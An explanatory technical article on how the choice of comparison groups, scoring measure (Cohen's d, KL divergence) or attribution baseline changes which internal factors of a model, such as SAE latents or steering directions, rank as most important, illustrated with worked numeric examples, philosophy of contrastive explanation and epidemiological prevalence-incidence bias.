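# How the choice of comparison decides which internal factors an explanation flags

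## How an explanation method turns two groups of data into a top factor

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained machine-learning model. When a neural network processes an input, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that activations carry rich information about a language model's computations but are opaque to human readers. Researchers therefore look for factors, which are internal variables that a person can name and follow. A factor's value varies from one input to the next, and an explanation can single it out.

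Many methods find the interesting factors by comparing two groups of data, such as conversations in which a chatbot behaves well and conversations in which it misbehaves. The researcher looks for the factors whose values differ most between the groups. The pair of groups is the contrast, and the factor with the largest difference is the top factor. A factor's score depends on the contrast as well as the model, so a researcher who divides the data differently can get a different top factor from the same model.

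Developers want such explanations for practical reasons. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from its long-term project of completely decomposing models to near-term safety work. That work includes investigating unwanted behaviour, which often requires knowing what a model was "thinking" or which features of the context drove its decision.

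### Where factors come from

Some factors exist because a researcher trained a model to produce them. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), two networks train together: an encoder compresses each observation into a few numbers, called latent variables, and a decoder rebuilds the observation from those numbers alone. The encoder gives a mean and a spread for each latent variable, and training penalises latents that stray far from a reference distribution, the prior. *MOSAIC* (Fan, Elhendawy and colleagues, 2026) builds a VAE for scientific time series. In one application, the encoder reduces 28 distance-based measurements of a small RNA molecule to four latent variables at each moment.

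In a language model the activations are already there, and the usual factor is a direction. The activations at one layer form a point in a space with a great many dimensions. A direction is an arrow in that space, and projecting the point onto the arrow gives a single number, namely how far the current activation lies along it. According to Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, truthfulness, refusal and sentiment are among the concepts for which researchers have found directions of this sort. A common recipe is the difference-of-means direction:

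v = (average activation in group 1) − (average activation in group 2)

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used it to locate the default personality of three open models. They had each model answer 240 questions as each of 275 characters and again as its ordinary self. They averaged the activations over the answers' tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Then they took the average for the ordinary assistant and subtracted the average over all the characters that the model had fully adopted. The position of an activation along the resulting arrow measures how close the model is to its usual persona. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) applies the same subtraction to 53 personality traits, using one set of responses written under instructions to show the trait and another under instructions to do the reverse.

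A sparse autoencoder (SAE) yields directions without any groups. It is a small extra network that researchers train on the activations of a finished language model, whose own weights stay frozen. In the version that *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) sets out, the encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer list z of nonnegative numbers, and the decoder turns z back into an approximation x̂. Training minimises

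‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sum of the entries of z)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second pushes most entries of z to zero, so only a few are active on any given token. Each entry is an SAE latent. Its direction is the matching column of the decoder, and its value measures how strongly that direction is present. Because few latents are active at once, each tends to correspond to something a person can recognise, such as text about dogs.

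Researchers adopted SAEs largely because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated jobs. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread the evidence for this, so the extra network may be unnecessary. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's output) have one main job. He offers this as a working hypothesis. If it holds up, neurons would often be the better factors, but ranking them by their difference between two groups would still give results that depend on the groups chosen.

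### From labels to a winner

The procedure starts by labeling each data point as belonging to one side of the contrast. In work on physical systems, this is the regime label, such as "folded" or "unfolded". In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined the SAE latents that other researchers associate with reasoning. They sampled 1,000 texts from a collection of worked reasoning, such as mathematics problems with detailed solutions, for one side and 1,000 ordinary web texts for the other, and cut all the texts into pieces of 64 tokens.

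Next the researcher computes each factor's value on each data point. A latent has a value on every token of a text, so the researcher must combine these values into one. Ma and colleagues took the maximum, so a latent that fires strongly on a single word counts as much as one that fires that strongly throughout. Lu and colleagues took the average instead.

Then comes the score. The most common one in this literature is Cohen's d, the difference between the two group means divided by their pooled standard deviation:

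d = (mean in group 1 − mean in group 2) / pooled standard deviation

With groups of equal size, the pooled standard deviation is the square root of the average of the two variances. Dividing by it puts all factors on one scale, since a gap of 2 units is large for a factor that hardly varies and small for one that varies by 10. By convention, a d of 0.2 counts as a small effect, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. Ma and colleagues kept the sign of d, which favours latents that are more active on reasoning text. Fan and colleagues dropped the sign, so a factor can also rank first because it is lower in the first group.

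An alternative is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. For distributions p and q it is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) · log( p(x) / q(x) )

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous values. It is zero only when p and q are identical. It also depends on the order: KL(p‖q) and KL(q‖p) are in general different numbers. Cohen's d registers only a shift in the mean, while KL divergence registers any difference in the distribution, including a change of spread.

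A small invented example has three factors, each normally distributed within two groups of equal size.

| Factor | Group 1: mean (SD) | Group 2: mean (SD) | Difference in means | Cohen's d | KL(group 1‖group 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5.0 (4.0) | 3.0 (4.0) | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Q | 1.2 (0.2) | 0.8 (0.2) | 0.4 | 2.0 | 2.00 |
| R | 2.0 (0.5) | 2.0 (2.0) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.92 |

Cohen's d ranks the factors Q, P, R. Q comes first although its means differ by only 0.4, because it varies so little within each group. KL divergence also ranks Q first but puts R above P, because R's spread is four times as wide in the second group, even though its mean is the same. When KL divergence is computed in the other order, KL(group 2‖group 1), R scores 6.11 and ranks above Q. If P, Q and R are the three coordinates of an activation, the difference-of-means direction is (2.0, 0.4, 0.0), which points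 almost entirely along P because this method doesn't divide by the spread.

How much the choice of score matters on real data varies. Ma and colleagues tried two other scores besides Cohen's d and got qualitatively consistent results. Fan and colleagues define their top factor by KL divergence, which stays the same when a latent variable is transformed by any invertible function, but in their experiments they rank by Cohen's d because it is more stable on limited data. When they compared the two scores on 12 trained models, the top three factors overlapped by 86% on average, but the same factor came first in only 8 models, so the top factor can depend on the score even when the groups stay the same.

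The researcher then ranks the factors and keeps the top one or a shortlist. Ma and colleagues kept 100 of the 16,384 latents in the SAEs they used for Google's Gemma 3 models. Across the main models, layers and reasoning collections they tested, the shortlist's average d ranged from 0.675 to 1.043, which is medium to large by the usual convention.

The last step is to interpret the top factor. For an SAE latent, researchers read the passages that activate it most and look for what they share. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated version in which a language model receives ten phrases that activate the latent and ten that do not, and writes a short description of the difference. Fan and colleagues can interpret a latent variable more directly because their data consist of named physical quantities. They use the decoder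 to see which of those quantities the variable influences most, and name it accordingly.

A high score does not show what a latent represents. Worked solutions differ from web text in vocabulary as well as reasoning, so a latent that only detects the word "wait" could score highly on the contrast that Ma and colleagues used. For this reason, they treat a top-ranked latent as a hypothesis.

### Steering as a check

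The usual causal test is steering, in which the researcher adds a multiple of a factor's direction to the model's activations while it runs and observes whether the model's behaviour changes. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* steers at strengths from 0 (unsteered) to 2.5. Lu and colleagues add their axis at a middle layer, at every token, and measure whether the model takes on other personas more or less readily.

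Testing every latent by steering is impractical, so the ranking usually decides which ones get tested at all. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes a two-step practice from earlier work at OpenAI. The researchers first picked the latents whose activity differed most between a model before and after a harmful round of training. Then they steered with each of those latents and had another language model grade the output. They could not steer with every latent because such an SAE typically has two million. Dupre la Tour and Mossing point out that the latents that differ most need not cause the behaviour, and that the most causally relevant ones may never reach the shortlist. If a badly chosen contrast leaves those latents out, the steering step will not find them.

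A positive steering result also doesn't prove that a latent represents reasoning. Steering with the "wait" latent could just make a model write "wait" more often and change the style of the text that follows. Ma and colleagues make this point about their own steering test.

### Where the choice of groups enters

In the procedure described so far, the groups matter only at the scoring step, after the factors are already in place. Jiang and colleagues work this way, using one finished SAE, with 65,536 latents and a fixed set of text descriptions, to compare any collections of documents. A latent's score is the share of documents in one collection in which it is active, minus the share in the other. They compare answers from Grok-4 with answers from nine other models, and then use the same SAE to compare answers written with and without a notice that the model is being evaluated. Because the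 SAE and the descriptions stay the same, any change in the top latent between the two comparisons comes from the change of groups.

Labels can also shape the factors themselves. When Fan and colleagues train their encoder, the prior predicts each latent variable from its recent past and the regime label. Changing the labels therefore changes the training objective, and retraining produces a different encoder with different latent variables. The ranking then uses the labels again. The third latent variable in one run need not correspond to the third in another, and a change in the top-ranked variable may reflect the new comparison, the new encoder, or both.

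Difference-of-means directions are an intermediate case. Computing one leaves the language model's weights unchanged, but the direction does not exist until someone chooses the two groups. Braun used seven types of prompt to build contrasts for the same target behaviours. The resulting vectors pointed in distinct directions, though they steered the model about equally well overall.

Finally, the choice of comparison can be hard to notice in an attribution method, which estimates how much each factor contributed to a particular output relative to a baseline. The baseline is an input or activation meant to be neutral. Dupre la Tour and Mossing use the average activation over a large set of prompts, so the choice of prompts determines one side of the comparison.

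"The same system" can therefore mean the same trained model with the same factors, as with Jiang and colleagues; the same language model with newly made directions; or only the same physical process, recorded once, with a new model built for each set of labels.

### A particle in two wells

Fan and colleagues give a simple example in which the ambiguity matters. A simulated particle moves in a landscape with two valleys, or wells, separated by a barrier. It usually stays in one well but occasionally crosses to the other. One variable tracks its position along the path between the wells, and three more set the depth of the left well, the depth of the right well and the height of the barrier. A researcher can use a state contrast, which labels each moment by the well the particle occupies, and look for the factor that differs most between left and right. Or the researcher can use a transition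 contrast, which keeps only the moments in the left well and separates those in which the particle will cross within the next 50 frames of the simulation (the horizon) from those in which it will stay. The landscape and variables are the same in both cases, but the researcher is asking where the particle is in the first and whether it is about to leave in the second.

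## Why redrawing the groups reorders the factors

Cohen's d and KL divergence both compare a factor's values in two groups, so a factor's score depends on which groups are compared. Changing the groups can therefore reorder the factors even when every label is correct.

### Three groups of conversations

Suppose a chatbot has two factors, one that responds to French and one that responds to medical topics. A researcher collects ordinary English chats (group 1), chats in French (group 2) and English chats about medicine (group 3). Within each group, both factors have a variance of 1. Their means, with the French factor listed first, are (0, 0) in group 1, (2, 0) in group 2 and (0, 1) in group 3. The table gives the absolute value of d for each contrast.

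| Contrast | d of French factor | d of medical factor | Top factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 against group 2 | 2.00 | 0.00 | French |
| Group 1 against group 3 | 0.00 | 1.00 | Medical |
| Group 2 against group 3 | 2.00 | 1.00 | French |
| Group 1 against groups 2 and 3 pooled | 0.82 | 0.47 | French |

The top three rows are differences in means, since the standard deviation is 1. KL divergence would give the same top factors, because it equals d²/2 for normal distributions with equal variance.

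For the pooled row, suppose half the pool comes from group 2 and half from group 3, and group 1 is as large as the whole pool. The French factor's mean in the pool is 1, halfway between 2 and 0. Its variance rises to 2, because each half's mean is one unit from the pool's mean, which adds 1² to the variance within the halves. The pooled standard deviation is √((1 + 2)/2), or about 1.22, so d is 1/1.22, or 0.82. For the medical factor, the mean is 0.5 and the variance is 1.25, so d is 0.5/1.06, or 0.47.

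A researcher who pools the unusual chats and keeps only the top factor will find the French factor and miss the medical one, even though the medical factor is all that distinguishes half of the pool from ordinary chats. The order flips when medical chats make up more than about 64% of the pool. At 80%, the medical factor scores 0.77 and the French factor 0.35. Two teams could therefore both compare "ordinary against unusual chats" and report different top factors, because that description omits the proportions of each kind of unusual chat.

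### Wrong labels are a different problem

Random label errors affect a ranking quite differently than a new contrast does, as a short derivation for Cohen's d shows. A ranking that changes with the labels is therefore not necessarily just noisy.

Suppose the two true groups are equally large. A factor has means μ₁ and μ₂ and pooled standard deviation σ, so d = (μ₁ − μ₂)/σ. Now someone flips each label with probability p, regardless of the factor's value. The data labelled "group 1" then consist of a fraction 1 − p of true members and a fraction p of strays from the other group, and likewise for "group 2". The labelled means are

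group 1: (1 − p)μ₁ + pμ₂

group 2: (1 − p)μ₂ + pμ₁

and they differ by (1 − 2p)(μ₁ − μ₂). The strays also widen each labelled group. Mixing two groups in proportions 1 − p and p adds p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₂)² to the variance within them, so the pooled variance becomes

σ² + p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₂)² = σ²(1 + p(1 − p)d²)

Dividing the new difference in means by the new standard deviation gives

d′ = (1 − 2p)d / √(1 + p(1 − p)d²)

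To check the order, square this and divide top and bottom by d²:

d′² = (1 − 2p)² / (1/d² + p(1 − p))

As long as p is below one half, a larger d makes 1/d² smaller and d′² larger, so the factors stay in the same order even though every nonzero score shrinks. With 10% of labels flipped, scores of 2 and 1 become 1.37 and 0.77. With 30% flipped, they become 0.59 and 0.36. At 50%, the labels carry no information and every score is zero.

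This result applies to the underlying distributions. In a finite sample, chance can still swap the order of two factors, and a smaller gap between their scores makes a swap more likely. With 100 points in each group, the standard error of each score is about 0.14, more than half the gap of 0.23 that remains at a 30% error rate.

The derivation also assumes that the labelling errors are unrelated to the factors. Suppose someone sorting chats into ordinary and French marks an ordinary chat as French whenever its medical factor exceeds 1, perhaps because Latin medical terms look foreign. If the factor is normally distributed, this mislabels 16% of the ordinary chats, and so 8% of all chats. The medical factor's d should be zero in this contrast, but it rises to about 0.5. Such errors partly redraw the groups. Where the labels also help to train the encoder, as in MOSAIC, even random errors might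 change the latents themselves, so the formula cannot replace an experiment.

### Baselines in attribution methods

An attribution method compares a single case with a baseline, and changing the baseline can reorder the factors, just as redrawing the groups can. This is true even of Integrated Gradients, which obeys strict rules. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed it to divide a network's output among its inputs. They argue that when people blame a cause, they implicitly compare what happened with a case where the cause was absent. A baseline input x′ represents that absence, and they suggest a black image for image networks and a vector of zeros for text.

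The calculation follows a straight line from the baseline to the actual input x. Along the way it averages the gradient, which is the rate at which the output F changes as input i changes. It then multiplies that average by the distance between the input's baseline value and its actual value:

credit to input i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the credits always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. Because completeness holds for every baseline x′, it can't help anyone choose one.

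The function f = 2a + 3b equals 14 at a = 4, b = 2. Its gradients with respect to a and b are 2 and 3 everywhere, so if the comparison values are a′ and b′, the credits are 2(4 − a′) for a and 3(2 − b′) for b.

| Baseline (a′, b′) | f at baseline | Credit to a | Credit to b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| (3, 0) | 6 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| (3, −2) | 0 | 2 | 12 | 14 |

Moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (3, 0) puts b ahead of a, although the function and the input are unchanged. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline where the output is close to zero, so that the credits divide up the output itself. That rules out (3, 0), but both (0, 0) and (3, −2) qualify. The credits add up to 14 with either baseline, but the order of a and b is reversed. The same paper proves that, among methods that add up gradients along a single path from baseline to input, only Integrated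 Gradients always treats interchangeable inputs alike. This theorem takes the baseline as given, so it doesn't help choose between the two.

Zero is a popular default baseline, but it can be a meaningful value. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) describes a model that estimates a patient's health risk partly from blood sugar. If the patient's blood sugar and the baseline are both 0, the difference is zero and blood sugar gets no credit, even though that level would be fatal. For the same reason, a black baseline image gives no credit to black pixels, even when the object is black. One remedy is to average over many baselines drawn from a distribution, but the article notes that this may only postpone the problem, since somebody has to choose the distribution.

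Averaging over baselines also makes attribution similar to a comparison of groups. For a linear function, averaging the credits over every case in one group, with baselines drawn from another, gives each input its coefficient times the difference between its two group means. Replacing the second group changes these credits for the same reason it changes d.

Attributions also depend on choices other than the baseline. With the baseline fixed at (0, 0), Integrated Gradients credits the output of min(a, b) at a = 1, b = 3 entirely to a. The Shapley–Shubik method, from economic work on cost sharing, gives each input half, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey methods of this type and trace their disagreements to five choices, including the choice of reference ("Compared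 to what?"). They conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method".

### Differences that the scores miss

Even with the right groups, a score can overlook the difference that matters. Cohen's d misses a change of spread, which KL divergence catches, but neither score catches a change in how a factor moves over time if its overall distribution of values stays the same. Consider a factor that follows the rule

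z(t) = φ · z(t − 1) + √(1 − φ²) · noise

where the noise is standard normal. For any φ between −1 and 1, the values settle into a distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. With φ = 0.95 the factor drifts slowly, and with φ = 0 it jumps to an unrelated value at every step. If the regime labels separate drifting stretches from jumpy ones, then d and KL are both zero, although the factor behaves completely differently in the two regimes. The researcher could find the difference by scoring pairs of successive values. The KL divergence of the drifting pairs from the jumpy pairs is 1.16.

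In MOSAIC, Fan and colleagues call a factor "regime-varying" if its dynamics differ between regimes, but they pick the top factor by comparing the distributions of each factor's values. They prove that, under their assumptions, the factor with the highest KL score is recoverable. That factor need not be the one whose dynamics changed, and in the example above it would not be.

Scoring factors one at a time can also miss a change in how they relate. Two latents might rise and fall together in one group but move in opposite directions in the other. If each latent has the same distribution of values in both groups, neither will be flagged.

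KL has one clear advantage over Cohen's d, which is that a factor's KL score stays the same when a researcher replaces the factor z with h(z), where h is a smooth invertible function. The replacement multiplies both groups' probability densities at each point by the same amount, 1/|h′(z)|, which cancels because KL depends on the densities only through their ratio. Cohen's d also stays the same if h only shifts or rescales the factor, but in general it changes if h is nonlinear. For example, suppose latent U is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and means 0 and 1 in the two groups, which gives d = 1, and latent V is similar but with d = 0.8. U ranks first by d, but replacing U with e^U lowers its d to 0.64, which puts V first. U's KL score is 0.5 both times and V's is 0.32, so KL ranks U first in both cases.

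This is a practical concern for MOSAIC, whose theory recovers each latent only up to an invertible function, so U and e^U are equally consistent with the data. A ranking by d therefore depends partly on the scale the encoder happens to learn. Fan and colleagues treat d as a stand-in that works when the groups differ mainly in their means.

The protection no longer holds when a transformation mixes factors. If the chatbot's French and medical factors are independent, a researcher could replace them with their sum and difference, each divided by √2. Both new factors would have a d of 1.41 between ordinary and French chats, so no single factor would rank first anymore.

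### Why this rather than that

Philosophers had already reached a similar view of explanation in general. In *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, Bas van Fraassen (1980) says that an explanation answers a why-question, which has three parts. The topic is the fact to be explained. The contrast class is the set of alternatives to it. The relevance relation determines what kind of reason would count, such as a motive or a physical mechanism. Two people can use the same words and ask different questions, because context usually supplies the contrast class.

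One of his examples, from *The Scientific Image* (1980), where he presented that theory, is "Why did Adam eat the apple?" Hunger can explain why Adam ate the apple rather than handing it back to Eve, but not why he ate it rather than some other fruit, since he would have been hungry either way. Sometimes a change of contrast leaves no answer at all. If a mother asks why her eldest son has paresis, a late complication of syphilis, when his brothers do not, the answer is that he had untreated syphilis. That answer fails if she asks why he has it when the other members of his country club, who all had untreated syphilis too, do not, and there may be no other answer. In a ranking of factors, untreated syphilis would come first when the son is compared with his brothers, but would show a difference of zero when he is compared with the club members.

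In *Making a Difference*, Lipton proposes a "difference condition", which says that to explain why P happened rather than Q, one should cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case of Q. A drought may explain why India has a famine this year rather than in other years. It does not explain why India has a famine when another drought-stricken country doesn't, but the Indian government's failure to store food might.

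Lipton models this on controlled experiments, in which two cases are as alike as possible except for the effect. Ideally, one would compare a patient with the same patient had he stayed healthy. Since nobody can observe that, researchers use a second patient instead, and whatever the two have in common drops out of the comparison, including things nobody has thought of. Comparing groups of activations also removes unknown shared factors, but it can remove indispensable causes too. A factor that a chatbot needs for every sentence may score zero because it is equally active in both groups. Lipton also admits that two real cases seldom differ in only one way, a difficulty Ma and colleagues faced when they compared worked solutions with ordinary web text.

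Alan Garfinkel, another philosopher who developed the contrastive view, illustrated it with a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton, which *50 words for snow 6 explanations and phenomena* notes is apocryphal. A priest asks Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton says it's because that's where the money is. The priest wanted to know why Sutton robs at all, but Sutton explained why he robs banks rather than other places. Researchers can easily make the same mistake with a top factor, which may correctly explain the contrast in the data without answering the question they had in mind.

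*Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) builds contrast classes into explanations of text classifiers. The last layer of such a model often gives each class a score w · h, where h is the model's internal representation of the text and w is the weight vector for that class. The model's preference for one class over another then depends only on how far h lies along the difference between the two weight vectors. The part of h at right angles to that difference affects both scores equally, so the method discards it. Choosing a different alternative class changes the direction, and therefore which part of h is kept.

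Researchers tested the idea on a model that reads two sentences and judges whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or is neutral. They studied word overlap, meaning that all the content words in the second sentence also occur in the first. They removed the linear trace of overlap from the representation and measured how much the predicted class lost relative to one alternative, on a scale from −1 to 1. When the model had predicted "follows", the loss was 0.433 relative to "neutral" but only 0.006 relative to "contradicts". So overlap was very important in the first comparison and almost irrelevant in the second, even though the model and the predicted class were the same.

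In *Why this and not that?*, Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025) define a contrastive explanation in formal logic as two differing parts plus a shared context. In an explanation of why one animal is a cat and another a dog, "cannot fly" belongs in the shared context, if anywhere, although it would distinguish either animal from a crow. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) distinguish two questions about image classifiers, "Why husky?" and "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" They point out that most tests of saliency maps, which highlight the influential parts of an image, check only answers to the first question.

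A factor that differs between two well-chosen groups still may not be a cause. Van Fraassen considers the proposal that a good answer makes the fact being explained more probable than its alternatives, and objects that a falling barometer would then explain a storm. A top factor could likewise predict an outcome without causing it. He also discusses a university that admitted a smaller share of women than of men because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Within each department, the rates were about the same. An applicant's sex therefore appears to matter in a comparison of admitted and rejected applicants across the whole university, but hardly at all in a comparison within one department.

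### Could importance belong to the system alone?

Many people will find this unsatisfying, with some reason, because a trained model's weights are fixed and its factors have the same effects whatever a researcher compares. If importance depends on the groups, a researcher could keep regrouping until a favourite factor came first. David Lewis's *Causal Explanation* holds that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. Lewis recognises contrastive questions as well as plain ones, but the history is the same whoever is asking. On this view, a contrast only selects part of that history, and one could hope to rank factors by their place in the whole of it, whatever groups are compared.

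Van Fraassen argues that even an omniscient being would not have a complete explanation independent of any question. It would have all the information needed to answer any why-question, but that information would not be an explanation until there was a question, just as a person is older only in relation to someone else. He borrows the case of a fatal car crash, in which a mechanic blames the brakes and a town planner blames the tall shrubs at the corner. The mechanic treats the shrubs as given and imagines better brakes, while the planner does the reverse. Each is right about what would have prevented the death, but neither factor is *the* cause. Lipton adds that a complete list of causes would be little help to the owner of a car that belches black smoke, because many of those causes also make the car run normally.

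These replies show that a full causal record doesn't by itself rank the factors. A ranking without contrasts might still be possible, and there are serious candidates. The simplest reads importance from the function's coefficients. These are the same whatever the data look like, but they change with the units. In f = 2a + 3b, b seems more important than a, but if a is a length in metres and someone records it in kilometres instead, its coefficient becomes 2,000. Curved functions are also difficult because their gradient varies from point to point. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so it gives x no importance, even though x alone raised the output to 1.

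Variance-based importance avoids both problems. It measures the share of the output's variance that comes from each input:

importance of a = Var(E[f | a]) / Var(f)

Here E[f | a] is the average output for a given value of a. The measure requires neither two groups nor a baseline input, and changing units doesn't affect it, so it is probably the best case for contrast-free importance. If a and b are independent and each has a variance of 1, then f = 2a + 3b has a variance of 4 + 9 = 13, and b accounts for 69% of it. If a has a variance of 9 instead, the total is 36 + 9 = 45, and a accounts for 80%. The ranking reverses even though the function is the same, because the measure depends on how much each input varies in some population. That reference distribution takes the place of the second group in the comparison.

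MOSAIC also needs such a reference. Fan and colleagues split the link between latents and observed quantities into main effects, which depend on one latent at a time, and interactions. They define this split relative to a product reference measure, a distribution under which the latents are independent. Suppose an observed quantity equals the product of two latents, u · v. If v averages 0 under the reference, u has no main effect, because the average of u · v for any given u is 0. If v averages 5, the main effect of u is a line with slope 5. The choice of reference can therefore decide whether an observed quantity appears in a latent's main-effect profile before anyone ranks the latents.

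The critics can still keep much of what they wanted. Once someone fixes the factors, the groups and the score, the result is a fact about the model and the data that anyone can check. Van Fraassen himself insists that context selects only among scientifically relevant factors. If a developer wants one stable ranking, everyday traffic is a sensible reference distribution.

But that default works poorly for rare events. Suppose 1% of the chatbot's conversations are about medicine and the rest are ordinary English chats. The medical ones add less than 1% to the variance of the medical factor, so they would barely affect an analysis of variance over everyday traffic. In a direct comparison with ordinary chats, the medical factor ranks first, with a d of 1. The moments just before a system changes state are often similarly rare.

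## Telling states apart and predicting a switch

The particle in the double well seldom crosses, so data labelled "left" and "right" come almost entirely from moments when no crossing is near. To find out what precedes a crossing, a researcher has to label the data differently.

### Two contrasts and a horizon

Let s(t) be the state of a system at time t, either A or B, and let z(t) be the value of one factor. The state contrast compares two distributions:

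p(z(t) | s(t) = A) and p(z(t) | s(t) = B)

The transition contrast needs a second label. The researcher picks a horizon of h time steps and sets y(t) = 1 if the system is in B at any of the times t + 1, …, t + h, and y(t) = 0 if it stays in A throughout. The comparison is then between

p(z(t) | s(t) = A, y(t) = 1) and p(z(t) | s(t) = A, y(t) = 0)

The factor is measured at time t alone, but the label depends on what happens afterwards, so a researcher can assign the label only from a recording. Switching from B to A is a separate transition contrast, and its top factor may be different.

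The moments before a switch and the moments they are compared with have to come from the same state. Suppose the particle has a 15% chance of leaving the left well within the horizon and a 5% chance of leaving the right one. It then spends about a quarter of its time in the left well. If a researcher pools the two wells, half of the moments before a switch come from the left well, compared with 23% of the other moments. The factor for "which well" gets a d of 0.58, although it can't help predict when the particle will leave its current well.

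Fan and colleagues' KL score works with any two-valued label, so it fits both contrasts. The meaning of a top factor therefore depends on how the researchers assigned the label.

### Scores as shifts in the odds

Bayes' rule connects the transition contrast to prediction. For a system in state A, it gives

odds of a switch, given z = overall odds of a switch × p(z | switch) / p(z | no switch)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, the number by which a factor's value multiplies the odds. The overall odds are the same for every factor, so factors differ only in their likelihood ratios, which depend on exactly the two distributions that the transition contrast compares.

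Both scores have a direct reading in these terms. KL(switch‖no switch) is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, averaged over the moments before a switch. It is therefore the average amount by which knowing the factor raises the log-odds of a switch when one is in fact coming. If the factor is normally distributed in both groups with the same standard deviation, then

log of the likelihood ratio = d × (z − midpoint of the two means) / standard deviation

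so each standard deviation adds d to the log-odds. With d = 1, a rise of one standard deviation multiplies the odds of a switch by about 2.7. The same algebra applies to a state contrast, except that there the odds are those of being in A rather than B.

A switch can be unlikely even when the score is high. If the overall odds of a switch are 1 to 999, a value that multiplies them by 20 raises the chance to only about 2%.

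### The barrier between the wells

The two contrasts can disagree completely, as in this double-well example with invented numbers. The barrier is low half the time, whichever well the particle is in. The particle switches wells within the horizon with probability 0.19 when the barrier is low and 0.01 when it is high, so the overall probability is the average of the two, 0.10.

In the state contrast, the barrier is low in 50% of the "left" moments and 50% of the "right" moments. Its d and KL score are both 0.

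For the transition contrast, Bayes' rule gives the share of moments with a low barrier in each group:

before a switch: 0.5 × 0.19 / 0.10 = 95%

otherwise: 0.5 × 0.81 / 0.90 = 45%

If a low barrier counts as 1 and a high barrier as 0, the means differ by 0.50. The variances are 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 and 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475. With equal weight on the two groups, the pooled standard deviation is √0.1475, or 0.38, so d is about 1.3, well above the conventional threshold for a large effect. (If the researcher keeps the natural proportions, with nine ordinary moments for each one before a switch, the pooled standard deviation is larger and d is 1.05.)

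The factor for "which well" separates left from right perfectly, so it ranks first in the state contrast. The transition contrast compares groups within one well, where this factor is constant. Its distribution is therefore the same in both groups, and no score can flag it.

A researcher who ran only the state contrast might wrongly conclude that the barrier is unimportant. The example assumes a factor that tracks the barrier exactly, but an encoder trained on real data may mix barrier height with position.

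### Marking a state without predicting entry

The reverse can also happen. Suppose everyone who is healthy has the same 0.01 chance of catching a certain illness each month. Half the population recovers slowly, with a 0.03 chance of recovery each month, and the other half recovers quickly, with a chance of 0.09. In the long run, the share of time that a person spends ill is

entry / (entry + exit)

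which is 0.01/0.04 = 25% for slow recoverers and 0.01/0.10 = 10% for fast ones. Slow recoverers therefore make up 71% of the sick on any given day but only 45% of the healthy. A factor that marks slow recovery has a d of 0.55 in the state contrast between sick and healthy people.

But the factor does not predict who will fall ill. Among healthy people, the chance of catching the illness within h months is 1 − 0.99^h for both types, so the factor's d is 0 at every horizon. It does predict recovery, with a d of −0.58 between sick people who recover in the next month and those who don't. The state contrast flagged the factor because the two types stay sick for different lengths of time.

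Epidemiologists know this problem well. *Classification of epidemiological study designs* (Pearce, 2012) treats the difference between incidence (new cases over a period) and prevalence (existing cases at a point in time) as the most fundamental one between types of study. Pearce warns that prevalence can differ between two groups because the disease lasts longer in one of them, so it is much harder to tell from prevalence whether an exposure causes the disease. For example, motor neurone disease and multiple sclerosis have similar incidence, but far fewer people are living with motor neurone disease because patients survive it for such a short time.

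In a stable population, the odds of having a disease equal its incidence among healthy people times its average duration. In Pearce's worked example, exposure doubles the incidence rate from 0.01 to 0.02 a year but does not change duration, so the prevalence odds also double, from 0.05 to 0.10. In the illness above, the odds triple from 1/9 to 1/3, entirely because of duration. Someone who saw only the prevalence figures could not tell whether incidence or duration had increased.

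Sackett (1979), in *Bias in Analytic Research*, lists the resulting error as prevalence-incidence bias, or Neyman bias. A study that recruits existing patients misses people who died or recovered quickly, so whatever lengthens survival looks like a risk factor. Kelsey, Hankinson and colleagues (1997) report a possible case in *Glutathione S-Transferase class μ deletion polymorphism and breast cancer*, a study of the deletion of a gene that helps to detoxify certain carcinogens. The deletion was present in 58% of 245 women who already had breast cancer and in 51% of 245 women who didn't, an odds ratio of 1.30. Among the patients, it was more common the longer they had survived, rising from 51% of those diagnosed in the previous four years to 68% of the longest survivors. For 240 women whose cancer appeared only after they had given blood, the relative risk was 1.08. The deletion seems to be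 associated with longer survival more than with getting the disease. The evidence is only suggestive, because both estimates are compatible with no effect and their confidence intervals overlap widely.

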